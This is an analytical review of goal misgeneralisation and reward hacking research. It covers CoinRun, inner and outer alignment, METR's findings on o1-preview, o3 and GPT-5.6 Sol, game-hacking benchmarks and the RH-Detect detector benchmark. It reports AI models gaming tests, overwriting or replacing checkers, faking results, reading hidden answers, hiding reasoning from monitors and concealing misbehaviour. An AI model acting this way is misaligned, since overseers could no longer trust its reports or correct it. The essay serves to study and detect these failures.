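The CoinRun agent is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because it kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, although its training reward was correct. The hard part of the definition is saying when a system is pursuing a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behaviour. Let τ be a record of what the agent did in a level. Perhaps it was acting to maximise some reward function R, or perhaps it was following a fixed rule d with no aim. Averaging over the candidate rewards and rules gives

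p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight each candidate gets before anyone looks at the behaviour. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward in the new setting and p_agent(τ) is on average the larger of the two. In a small grid, a simulated policy that walked to where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. One that mostly wandered at random came out at 0.07. Langosco and colleagues concede that sensible weights are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

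The definition in Shah and colleagues covers any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. It assumes that the feedback in training was correct. In the new setting, the system must be capable of the intended task, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. A system is "capable" of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take much less training than learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour "fits" a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. The definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or to have any desire to pursue it.

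The evidence that the CoinRun agent meets the capability condition is indirect. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 100,000 further steps on levels with moved coins, whereas standard training takes 200 million steps. Their method produced two candidate rewards, and a person picked the right one. The agent then collected 71.70 percent of the coins, so it improved quickly but was still well short of mastery.

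The condition excludes plain breakdowns. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improvements in general skill, which would normally help an agent in new settings, can make the second kind of failure worse.

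### The same pattern in language models

Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralisation in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering, because it had learned to always ask a question first.

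*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) provides a closer parallel to CoinRun. The researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to go by the answer's position, and this also showed up on data from outside the training set. Although its title uses "reward hacking", the paper describes the setup as goal misgeneralisation, because "A" was the correct answer to every training question.

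*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats both goal misgeneralisation and emergent misalignment as unintended generalisation. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated settings. The comparison has limits, since the CoinRun agent did nothing bad in training.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) anticipated the CoinRun result in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with an imaginary maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to go to doors or to red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a maze with blue doors and red objects that weren't doors.

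Researchers divided the problem of alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means that the reward matches what the programmers want. The boat was an outer failure because it pursued points, which were not what the programmers wanted. Inner alignment means that the goal the system learns matches the reward. The CoinRun agent was an inner failure because it was rewarded for getting the coin but learned a different goal.

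Hubinger and colleagues apply "inner alignment" only to a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that searches for actions or plans scoring well on an objective stored inside it. Langosco and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show that the agent is one. A network that had just learned a habit of moving right would behave the same way. The CoinRun result is therefore an inner alignment failure only in the looser sense that is now common, where a system's goal is whatever its behaviour suggests.

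The case still rules out defining misalignment as reward hacking. The agent is misaligned in the ordinary sense because it didn't behave as its designers wanted, yet it exploited no flaw in its reward. In training it earned points by collecting coins, as intended. In the test levels it passed up available points, whereas the boat outscored human players. The formal definitions of reward hacking don't apply either, because no policy can gain on the proxy and lose on the true reward when the two are the same function.

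### Was the reward really correct?

In every training level, reaching the end meant reaching the coin, so a reward for reaching the end would have given the same points. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that training therefore favoured neither goal, and say this made the failure unavoidable if the learning algorithm happened to favour the wrong one. A critic can therefore say that the designers specified the training setup poorly, because they wrote a good reward function but chose levels that didn't distinguish it from a reward for reaching the end.

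*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that, if training succeeds in optimising its objective, any failure to carry over to deployment is an outer failure. A commenter on *Pop quiz*, an Alignment Forum post about classifying such failures, gives a causal argument for describing them this way. The reward that a function would have given in a situation that never came up in training did not influence the finished system, so it makes little sense to classify the system's failures by that reward.

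One reply is that the two game agents need different repairs. Moving a few coins largely fixed the CoinRun agent without a change to the reward function. More training would not have fixed the boat agent, because its reward favoured circling. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also leaves the reward unchanged. Its method tries to minimise the agent's worst expected shortfall from the best possible score, rather than maximise its average score on a fixed set of levels. This reduces goal misgeneralisation but doesn't prevent every case.

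Another reply is that agents can learn the wrong goal even when their training contains enough information to identify the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever one of the monsters chasing it caught it. Shields earned no points but destroyed any monster that hit them. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and neglected the apples, even though only apples had earned it points in training. Training with 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, fixed the problem.

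The critic can answer that the apples affected the score too little in those short episodes, and that this too was poor specification. But then every failure to generalise counts as poor specification, even that of the agent that got stuck when its view was upside down. The critic is right that a correct reward function doesn't determine what an agent will learn. But even if the CoinRun agent's training levels were badly chosen, it isn't a reward hacker, because it went on to score poorly and so didn't game its score.

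A stricter standard for feedback would make the case look more like reward hacking. *Pop quiz* considers calling feedback good only if it rewards good results reached for the right reasons. By that standard, the CoinRun agent's feedback was flawed from the start, because it rewarded the agent for coins picked up on the way to somewhere else. The multiple-choice models likewise got credit for right answers they hadn't worked out, which may be why "reward hacking" seemed a natural name for what they did. But almost every reward in use depends only on behaviour, so nearly all of them would count as flawed.

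### Sorting failures by cause

*Outer vs inner misalignment* describes two ways to sort failures. The first way is to apply the original reward in the new setting. The failure is outer if the unwanted behaviour scores high and inner if it scores low. This is easy in CoinRun, where a program computes the reward. It is much harder if the reward came from human judgements and the new setting is very different, because people could reasonably extend those judgements in several ways. The second way is to ask whether the training rewards or the learner's own tendencies were the main cause, but both contribute to everything a policy does.

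Shah and colleagues met this difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training had mostly rewarded informative answers to innocent questions, this was goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues did not decide between these explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems at once.

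*Pop quiz* reports an informal survey of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. They heard a story in which an AI wrote useful code while people judged its work accurately, then forced people to approve useless code after deployment. Most called this outer misalignment. When the story added that the AI had written good code in training only to trick people, almost all called it inner misalignment, although this detail was consistent with the shorter version. The post still treats the boat and CoinRun as clear cases, but it advises against sorting arbitrary failures this way. According to *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, people must first decide what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for, and the cause they identify will depend partly on that decision.

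For the CoinRun agent, only the answer to the first of the six questions differs from the boat's.

| Question | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|
| Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | No. The designers wanted the coin and rewarded only the coin, though the training levels didn't separate it from the end of the level. |
| Did developers train the system on that measure? | Yes. |
| Did the system act competently? | Yes. It avoided obstacles and usually reached the end of the level. |
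| Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? | There is no sign of it. A visible coin hardly affected the critic's estimates. |
| Did the system interfere with the measuring? | No. |
| Did anyone come to harm? | No. |

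## Language models that cheat on stated tasks

Unlike the game agents, language models usually get instructions in words, which they can disobey, and they often see the tests that their work must pass. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, has caught models passing such tests without doing the work. In one case, which *confusion around the term reward hacking* recounts, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program for fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) without changing what the program did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the program copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy so that it appeared to have been fine-tuned.

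According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR reported in 2025 that models, especially OpenAI's o3, cheated unusually often on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research-engineering tasks. OpenAI had trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (OpenAI, 2025).

METR called the cheating "reward hacking" because other researchers do, but noted in a footnote that the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR took the cheating as evidence that the models had learned to cheat for reward in training, and that this behaviour had carried over to similar tasks. When a commenter quoted the footnote under the LessWrong post, the post's author replied that METR's results don't fully support this conclusion, because other kinds of training could have produced the same behaviour.

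### A newer measurement

Testers have mostly found cheating by reviewing what a model did. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases were found after the fact, in frontier systems that are impractical to study under controlled conditions. To get around this, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and had a program record whether models took them.

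Twelve models played text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, with access to a simulated file system. In some single-player games, the files included the solution or revealed a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, a model could find its opponent's instructions or a file that let it insert text into what the opponent read. Each run consisted of three games in a row and counted as a hack if the model took any of these opportunities in any game. The table gives the share of runs with a hack for six of the models and the average for all twelve.

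| Model | Solution file | Bug in the game | Reading opponent's instructions | Altering opponent's input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

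How often a model uses one kind of hack poorly predicts how often it uses another. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom exploited bugs but often interfered with its opponent, while o3 did the reverse. So even cheating at games doesn't seem to be a single disposition that varies in strength between models.

In separate experiments with five models, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate for every model, but not to zero. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when threatened.

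The percentages are rough because each rests on at most 65 runs. The program also counted a model as a hacker if it opened the solution file, whether or not it used the answer. The opportunities to cheat were planted in games, so the results are a better guide to differences between models than to how often people will encounter cheating in ordinary work.

### A relation to training and a behaviour

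The LessWrong post distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming by what one has to know to diagnose each. A model M exploits a misspecified reward when it has learned a strategy that scores high on R, the reward function developers trained it on, but low on R′, the true reward. Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. proposed formal definitions about the same contrast. Nobody can diagnose misspecified-reward exploitation from behaviour alone, because a model with a different training history might behave the same way.

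In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that someone stated to it. It satisfies a measure, such as a set of tests in the prompt, but defeats the intention behind the task, which is usually the user's rather than the developer's. A tester who knows the task can recognise the cheating from a record of the run, without access to the training. METR's cases are all task gaming. The boat is a clear case of misspecified-reward exploitation but not of task gaming.

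Sycophancy shows how a language model can exploit its training reward without gaming a task. If the reward model that scores its answers favours flattery more than the developers intended, training will reinforce flattery. When a user later asks for an opinion on a poem, a flattering reply doesn't cheat on a test, because the user hasn't set one. The post gives a more trivial example, in which a reward model makes a language model overuse the word "genuinely". In a more worrying example, a model may learn to disguise its reasoning if developers penalise suspicious reasoning.

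A model that earns reward in training by overwriting its tests is both gaming a task and exploiting a misspecified reward. The author objects that using one name for both encourages people to infer one from the other. One study that the post discusses introduces specification gaming with examples from training, then shows that finished models cheat at chess, without examining any training. A reader could easily conclude that the study found a fault in the models' training rewards.

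### Cheating after training on correct answers

If every case of task gaming came from a flawed training reward, the distinction would matter less in practice. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples of honest work. (The names are LessWrong usernames.)

Experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers, but one test would list 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, a model has to add a special case for those inputs, which the experimenters counted as a hack.

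The experiment had three steps:

1. They generated solutions with an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing exceptions. Under this instruction, 28 percent of the solutions were hacks.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of a language-model judge and a check by hand. This left 146 examples.
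3. They deleted the instruction to hack and trained the model on the honest solutions, together with the reasoning that had led to them.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model. Keeping the instruction in place during training reduced hacking, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The likely explanation is that training reinforced thinking about the tests along with the honest answers. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases, 32 percent expressed an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noticed that one was wrong. In some, the model considered writing an exception but decided against it. Without the instruction to hack, the model also had to learn to think about the tests unprompted.

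The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that these honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A commenter objected that the ordinary training had kept the instruction to hack, so the model might have learned to hack only when told to.

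The feedback was correct about the final answers, which is what "perfect labels" means here. By the stricter standard that *Pop quiz* considers, which demands good results for the right reasons, some of it was flawed, much as the CoinRun agent's feedback was. The LessWrong post rejects another possible defence of the single term, which is that all training has an implicit reward and this training rewarded hack-minded reasoning. It objects that almost any unwanted behaviour would then count as misspecified-reward exploitation. The objection seems right, since a term that covers whatever training produces does not identify a fault that a designer could fix.

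The experimenters confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why frontier models cheat today.

### Cheating after reading about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, went further and used no examples of task-solving. They had a language model write two large collections of fictional documents about Claude that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. In one collection, Claude sought reward and often hacked, and in the other it never did. They trained models on one collection or the other, then gave them requests that slightly encouraged hacking, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone.

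In the largest model of one series, the share of responses that another model judged to be reward hacks was 4.7 percent at baseline, 9.1 percent after the documents about a hacking Claude, and 3.5 percent after those about an honest one. In Haiku, a separate model, the corresponding shares were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 percent. There were exceptions, including the second-largest model of the series, in which documents about a hacking Claude did not increase hacking. Hu and colleagues could not explain why.

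No reward was used before this test, so a flawed reward cannot have caused the increase. But many of the hacks were mild. The criteria for the phone review included exaggerating the phone's features and using too many superlatives, which is closer to the padded letter of recommendation than to the replaced checker. Overwriting a program's tests was far rarer. After a further round of training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the hacking documents tried this in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent without them.

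After realistic further training, the rate of attempts to overwrite tests was zero or within error of zero, and milder hacking showed only slight increases. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Together with the experiment on correct labels, it shows that task gaming can arise without a misspecified reward reinforcing it. Neither experiment measures how often this happens in models that people use, and METR's explanation remains plausible for o3.

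The post mentions another possible route, which is still speculation. A model might learn persistence from sound rewards and carry it too far, cheating when it should admit that it has failed.

### Do the two problems need different remedies?

The LessWrong post argues that the cause of the cheating affects both the remedy and the risks. If a flawed reward taught a model to cheat, developers can repair the reward or make the training tests harder to exploit. If the cheating has another source, repairing the reward may not remove it, and the post suggests making models less intent on appearing successful and more willing to report failure. A model that games tasks subtly might do poor research on AI safety, where success is hard to measure, even if its training rewards were sound. If a flawed reward reinforced the cheating, the misbehaviour might also spread to unrelated conduct.

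The same remedy can reduce a clear case of each problem, at least when a flawed training signal causes both. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the technique from the experiment on correct labels. It generates answers from prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers as though the prompts had permitted it. Although the training signal remains flawed, models learn less sycophancy and are less prone to overwrite the functions that evaluate their code. The effect on a model that learned to cheat from documents is less clear.

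### Models that seek reward, and the case for a broad term

The LessWrong post concedes that the distinction nearly disappears if a model in training can work out how its answers are scored and cares about a high score for its own sake. For such a model, training is itself a task. If it flatters the user because it has inferred that flattery scores well, it is cheating at that task, although nobody stated the task to it. The post says that the lack of a stated task may not matter here.

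To the author's knowledge, nobody has yet observed a model that cares about reward in general, and giving misalignment and reward hacking a single definition would mean assuming that such models are typical. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with documents, reasoning about how to obtain reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent of responses in the largest model tested. That is far from caring about reward in general, but it suggests that such a model isn't purely hypothetical.

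Still, there is a good case for keeping the broad usage. In both phenomena, a system scores well on a proxy but fails to do what someone wanted, and even the LessWrong post says this is why they share a name. A specification can be a reward function, a set of tests or a sentence in a prompt, and it seems useful to have one term for meeting it literally while defeating its purpose. The term's association with training may be partly historical. Older agents seldom carried their tricks into new settings, so people mostly saw them in the settings where the agents were rewarded.

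In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) uses the term in this broad sense. He lists user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests together as proxies for what people care about, and calls a strategy reward hacking if it scores highly but is undesirable and unintended. A reader who wants to know whether models can be trusted with a piece of work may not need to know which of these proxies supplied a training reward.

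Using "reward hacking" in the broad sense is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions about training from it. The post recommends reserving the term for exploiting a misspecified reward, which would prevent such conclusions. But outside testers then couldn't use the term for most of what they see, because they seldom know what a developer rewarded.

### Three values for one time horizon

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's score can depend on how cheating is counted. METR sums up a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the horizon isn't how long the model can keep running.

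An invented example shows how cheating affects the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths.

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 6 | 1 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 90, 70 and 30 percent. The rate passes through 50 percent at about 8 hours, halfway between 4 and 16 on a logarithmic scale. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 90, 80 and 90 percent. They never fall to 50 percent, so any horizon is a guess about tasks longer than those tested. If the tester discards the cheated runs, the rates are 90, 78 and 75 percent, but only four runs remain at the longest length.

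METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. For instance, Sol used trial submissions to learn about hidden tests and extracted hidden code that revealed an expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
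| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time human work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

Each treatment depends on an assumption about what the model would have done had it not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed, which may underrate a model that took a shortcut it didn't need. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the runs isn't neutral if models cheat most on tasks they can't do, because it then removes likely failures. Roth and colleagues found a link between difficulty and hacking, which gives some reason to suspect this pattern, although they did not test Sol.

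The lowest figure is the most useful for someone who wants honest work, because it counts a task as not done if the model cheated on it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* uses that figure to place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol clearly ahead of Opus. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had a right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

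For this test, METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation, or using strategies that the task disallowed, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. METR could apply this definition without knowing what OpenAI had rewarded in training, but applying it still requires judging what a task allows. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

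The six questions have less uniform answers here than for the game agents.

| Question | Language models that cheat on stated tasks |
|---|---|
| Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | Yes. A model could pass the tests or win the game without doing the task as intended. |
| Did developers train the system on that measure? | Not on METR's scores, which gave the models no reward. Training may have rewarded similar cheating. |
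| Did the system act competently? | Yes, at finding and using weaknesses. It may have been unable to do the task honestly. |
| Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? | Sometimes the signs are strong. Some models hacked after instructions had forbidden it, and METR noted that Sol concealed misbehaviour. |
| Did the system interfere with the measuring? | In some cases. Overwriting a test does, but reading a hidden answer leaves the test working. |
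| Did anyone come to harm? | Not in these tests, though OpenAI agents in a later evaluation broke into a real company's systems. |

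## A benchmark that pools eleven reward-hacking datasets

Researchers have published many collections of reward-hacking examples, each with its own labels and format, so a detector that does well on one may do badly on another. Quan and colleagues built RH-Detect to make results comparable. They converted the relevant parts of eleven public datasets, 92,761 rows in all, to a single format. Almost three-quarters of the rows are multiple-choice questions, and most of the others are free-form answers or records of agents using tools.

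The "hacking" and "clean" labels come from the original datasets. Quan and colleagues based their six categories on what the datasets contained rather than on a theory of reward hacking. The table gives an example of each category and the accuracy of one of the better detectors, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Category | Example | Accuracy | Responses tested (at most) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Output style gaming | Padding a letter of recommendation with superlatives | 94.7% | 2,261 |
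| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user's opinion whether or not it is correct | not tested | 0 |
| Evaluation gaming | Storing the expected answers to a document-sorting test instead of writing a program that sorts | 91.7% | 1,976 |
| Environment exploitation | Changing a time limit so that a test passes, without fixing the code | 67.4% | 43 |
| Reward tampering | Replacing the function that checks an arithmetic puzzle with one that passes everything | 99.7% | 334 |
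| Deception | Reading the answer to a Wordle game from a file, then inventing plausible guesses | 92.1% | 407 |

For this test, Quan and colleagues used six language models with no special training. They showed each model a task and a response and asked how likely the response was to be reward hacking. They used six of the eleven datasets. Sycophancy is missing because it occurs only in the multiple-choice questions.

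The usual measure of such a detector is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen clean response. If a detector gives two hacks scores of 90 and 40, and two clean responses scores of 60 and 10, the hack scores higher in three of the four pairs of a hack and a clean response, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

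The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962, and the worst, GPT-5 Nano, had 0.817. The four stronger detectors with complete results were nearly perfect on reward tampering and worst on environment exploitation. GPT-5 Nano got only 57.8 percent of the tampering cases right, but it beat the other four on environment exploitation with 79.1 percent. The comparison on environment exploitation is weak because it uses at most 43 examples.

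The tampering result also needs careful interpretation. All 334 examples come from one dataset, Countdown-Code, and half of them are honest. A response in this dataset counts as hacking exactly when one particular check is missing from the rewritten test file. A detector may score well because the cases are so alike, in which case its score would be weak evidence that it can detect other kinds of tampering.

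### Does reward tampering belong with the rest?

The case for treating tampering separately is that it changes the measure, whereas the boat and the padded letter exploit a measure that stays as it was. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make this difference precise with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, including what an agent's actions can affect. Write the reward at step t as

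Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where S is the state of the world and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function that the computer actually runs. Designers want the agent to gain reward along the path from action to state to reward. If the agent can also change Θ, there is a second path, from action to reward function to reward. An agent that plans for high reward then has a reason to use that path as well.

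Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from tampering with the reward function's input. That input may be only an observation, such as a camera image, which an agent can alter without improving the state of the environment. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes is a simple example.

One of their remedies is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function later. In an invented example, a model faces ten puzzles and can solve four. Solving those four earns 4 points. If the model instead replaces the checker and solves nothing, the new checker would award 10 points, but the current one would award 0. A model that judges plans by the current checker therefore has no reason to replace it.

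This remedy would not stop the boat from circling, because its original score already rewarded circling. Tampering and a badly chosen reward can therefore need different remedies.

Researchers disagree about whether tampering counts as reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues and Quan and colleagues include it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, treat tampering and "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a misspecified reward function, as two sources of reward hacking. Anyone who uses "reward hacking" to mean only reward gaming excludes tampering. Skalse and colleagues call tampering a special case of reward hacking and object that the line between tampering and gaming is imprecise. If the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise them, so an agent that tampers would be exploiting a gap in the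 reward function.

The objection is sound in principle, but it requires a reward function that anticipates every way of altering it and still works after being altered. Where designers can't write one, it still matters whether the current function already rewards the behaviour or the agent must change the function first.

Even within RH-Detect, the boundaries between categories are unclear. It classifies overwriting a grading function as reward tampering, modifying a test as evaluation gaming, and patching the program that runs the tests as environment exploitation. An example's category mostly depends on how its original dataset labeled it. In Countdown-Code, the model rewrites a file called test.py. The same edit in TRACE, another source dataset, would probably have been classified as evaluation gaming.

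### One hypothesis for four levels of hacking

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, start from a theory and derive their categories from it. They call it the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, or PCH. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truth, tone and safety. Training needs a single score. If z stands for all the relevant features, x for the prompt and y for the answer, the evaluator computes

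e(x, y) = C(z; x, y),

where C compresses the features into a number. Compression loses information, so different answers can get the same score. A valid proof and an invented argument that reaches the same conclusion may be equal as far as the evaluator is concerned.

According to the hypothesis, two other processes turn this loss into hacking. Training optimizes strongly for high scores and finds the evaluator's blind spots, because exploiting them is often an easier way to score well than doing the task well. The evaluator and the policy also adapt to each other as developers revise the evaluator and train again, which can leave both with the same blind spots.

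Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels according to what the policy exploits:

- At the feature level, it exaggerates surface traits that raters tend to like, such as length or agreement.
- At the representation level, it takes a shortcut to an acceptable answer and presents reasoning that it did not use.
- At the evaluator level, it exploits the judge, for instance with text that manipulates a language model acting as one.
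- At the environment level, it alters the tests, logs or tools through which the evaluator sees the work. Reward tampering belongs here.

They describe the levels as escalating with greater capability and stronger optimisation, but Quan and colleagues warn against treating their own six categories as a scale of severity.

Some evidence supports an escalation. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on increasingly exploitable tasks. Models that learned the earlier, easier kinds of gaming were more likely to exploit later tasks, and in some cases a model tampered with its reward without having been trained to tamper. They also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read models' written reasoning. When training began to take the monitor into account, models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking, as one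 would expect from mutual adaptation.

PCH's first condition is almost impossible to refute, because any usable measure leaves something out. The boat's score compresses what people want from a race, but so does a score that produces good racing. Like Goodhart's law, PCH doesn't identify in advance which proxies will fail. It becomes testable when it makes claims about how much hacking occurs. With the model and the strength of training held fixed, hacking should fall if the evaluator sees more of the relevant features. If hacking didn't fall, compression would be a poor explanation. Hacking should also increase as training optimizes harder for the same flawed score.

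The order of the levels is testable too. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained models on three hackable tasks and tracked when the proxy reward and true performance diverged. They diverged earliest and most abruptly with code gaming, which includes altering the checks in a test, and stayed together for a long time with sycophancy, a feature-level hack. Because the tasks differed, the comparison doesn't show that one model skipped a level, but it suggests that how easy a hack is to find may matter more than its place in the hierarchy.

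Some cases that people call reward hacking fall outside the mechanism PCH proposes. Hu and colleagues increased mild hacking by training models on documents about reward hacking, with no reward to exploit. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation as synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, yet the CoinRun agent's reward function matched what its designers wanted. Tampering also fits awkwardly, because compression explains why one evaluator gives two answers the same score, whereas a model that replaces the evaluator gets its score from a different one. PCH may explain well how flawed rewards produce hacking, but it could explain every instance only if "reward hacking" had a narrower meaning.

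### Against a single rate

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. They also see a common pattern, in which optimisation or selection exposes a mismatch between a proxy and its target, but they do not claim that all the failures have a single settled cause.

Ulurmak and Kurban borrow four ways a proxy can fail from Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Selecting for a high score may also select for luck in the measurement. A relationship that holds for ordinary scores may break down at extreme ones. A proxy may accompany the goal without causing it, so that raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. Or someone may game the proxy on purpose. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that a symptom such as evaluation gaming isn't enough to tell which of these has happened, and that each diagnosis needs evidence of its own mechanism.

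They also did not average effects across incompatible studies, which measured different outcomes under different conditions. They recommend reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately instead of giving one safety score.

In RH-Detect, Gemini's overall accuracy is 93.4 percent, which depends mainly on style gaming and evaluation gaming, the two largest categories. If the five tested categories had equal weight, the same answers would score about 89 percent. A single "reward-hacking rate" for a model would also rise or fall with the mixture of tests. That rate is still useful for comparing models on a fixed mixture, as long as it isn't taken to measure the strength of one underlying tendency.

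### Do the categories share anything inside a model?

If different kinds of hacking produce similar patterns inside a network, a detector trained on one kind should also detect another. To test this, Beigi and colleagues trained one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a reward model by exploiting its weaknesses. They also trained a small classifier, the Auditor, to distinguish exploitative answers from genuine ones. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

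An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias (the tendency to reward long answers) transferred well to the other, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Auditors tested on the same kind of hack they were trained on averaged 0.82. Transfer to or from code gaming gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above guessing.

This is the most useful design for the question because it crosses three kinds of hack with one another. However, the weak transfer may partly reflect the difference between code and prose, rather than differences between the kinds of hack. And the Auditor examines the model that gives the scores, so its results are evidence of how a judge represents hacks, not of how the hacking model does.

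The hacking behaviour generalised more widely than the detector did. Training the Hacker on code gaming alone raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Beigi and colleagues compared these figures with those of a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, so some of the increase might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from a specific habit of hacking.

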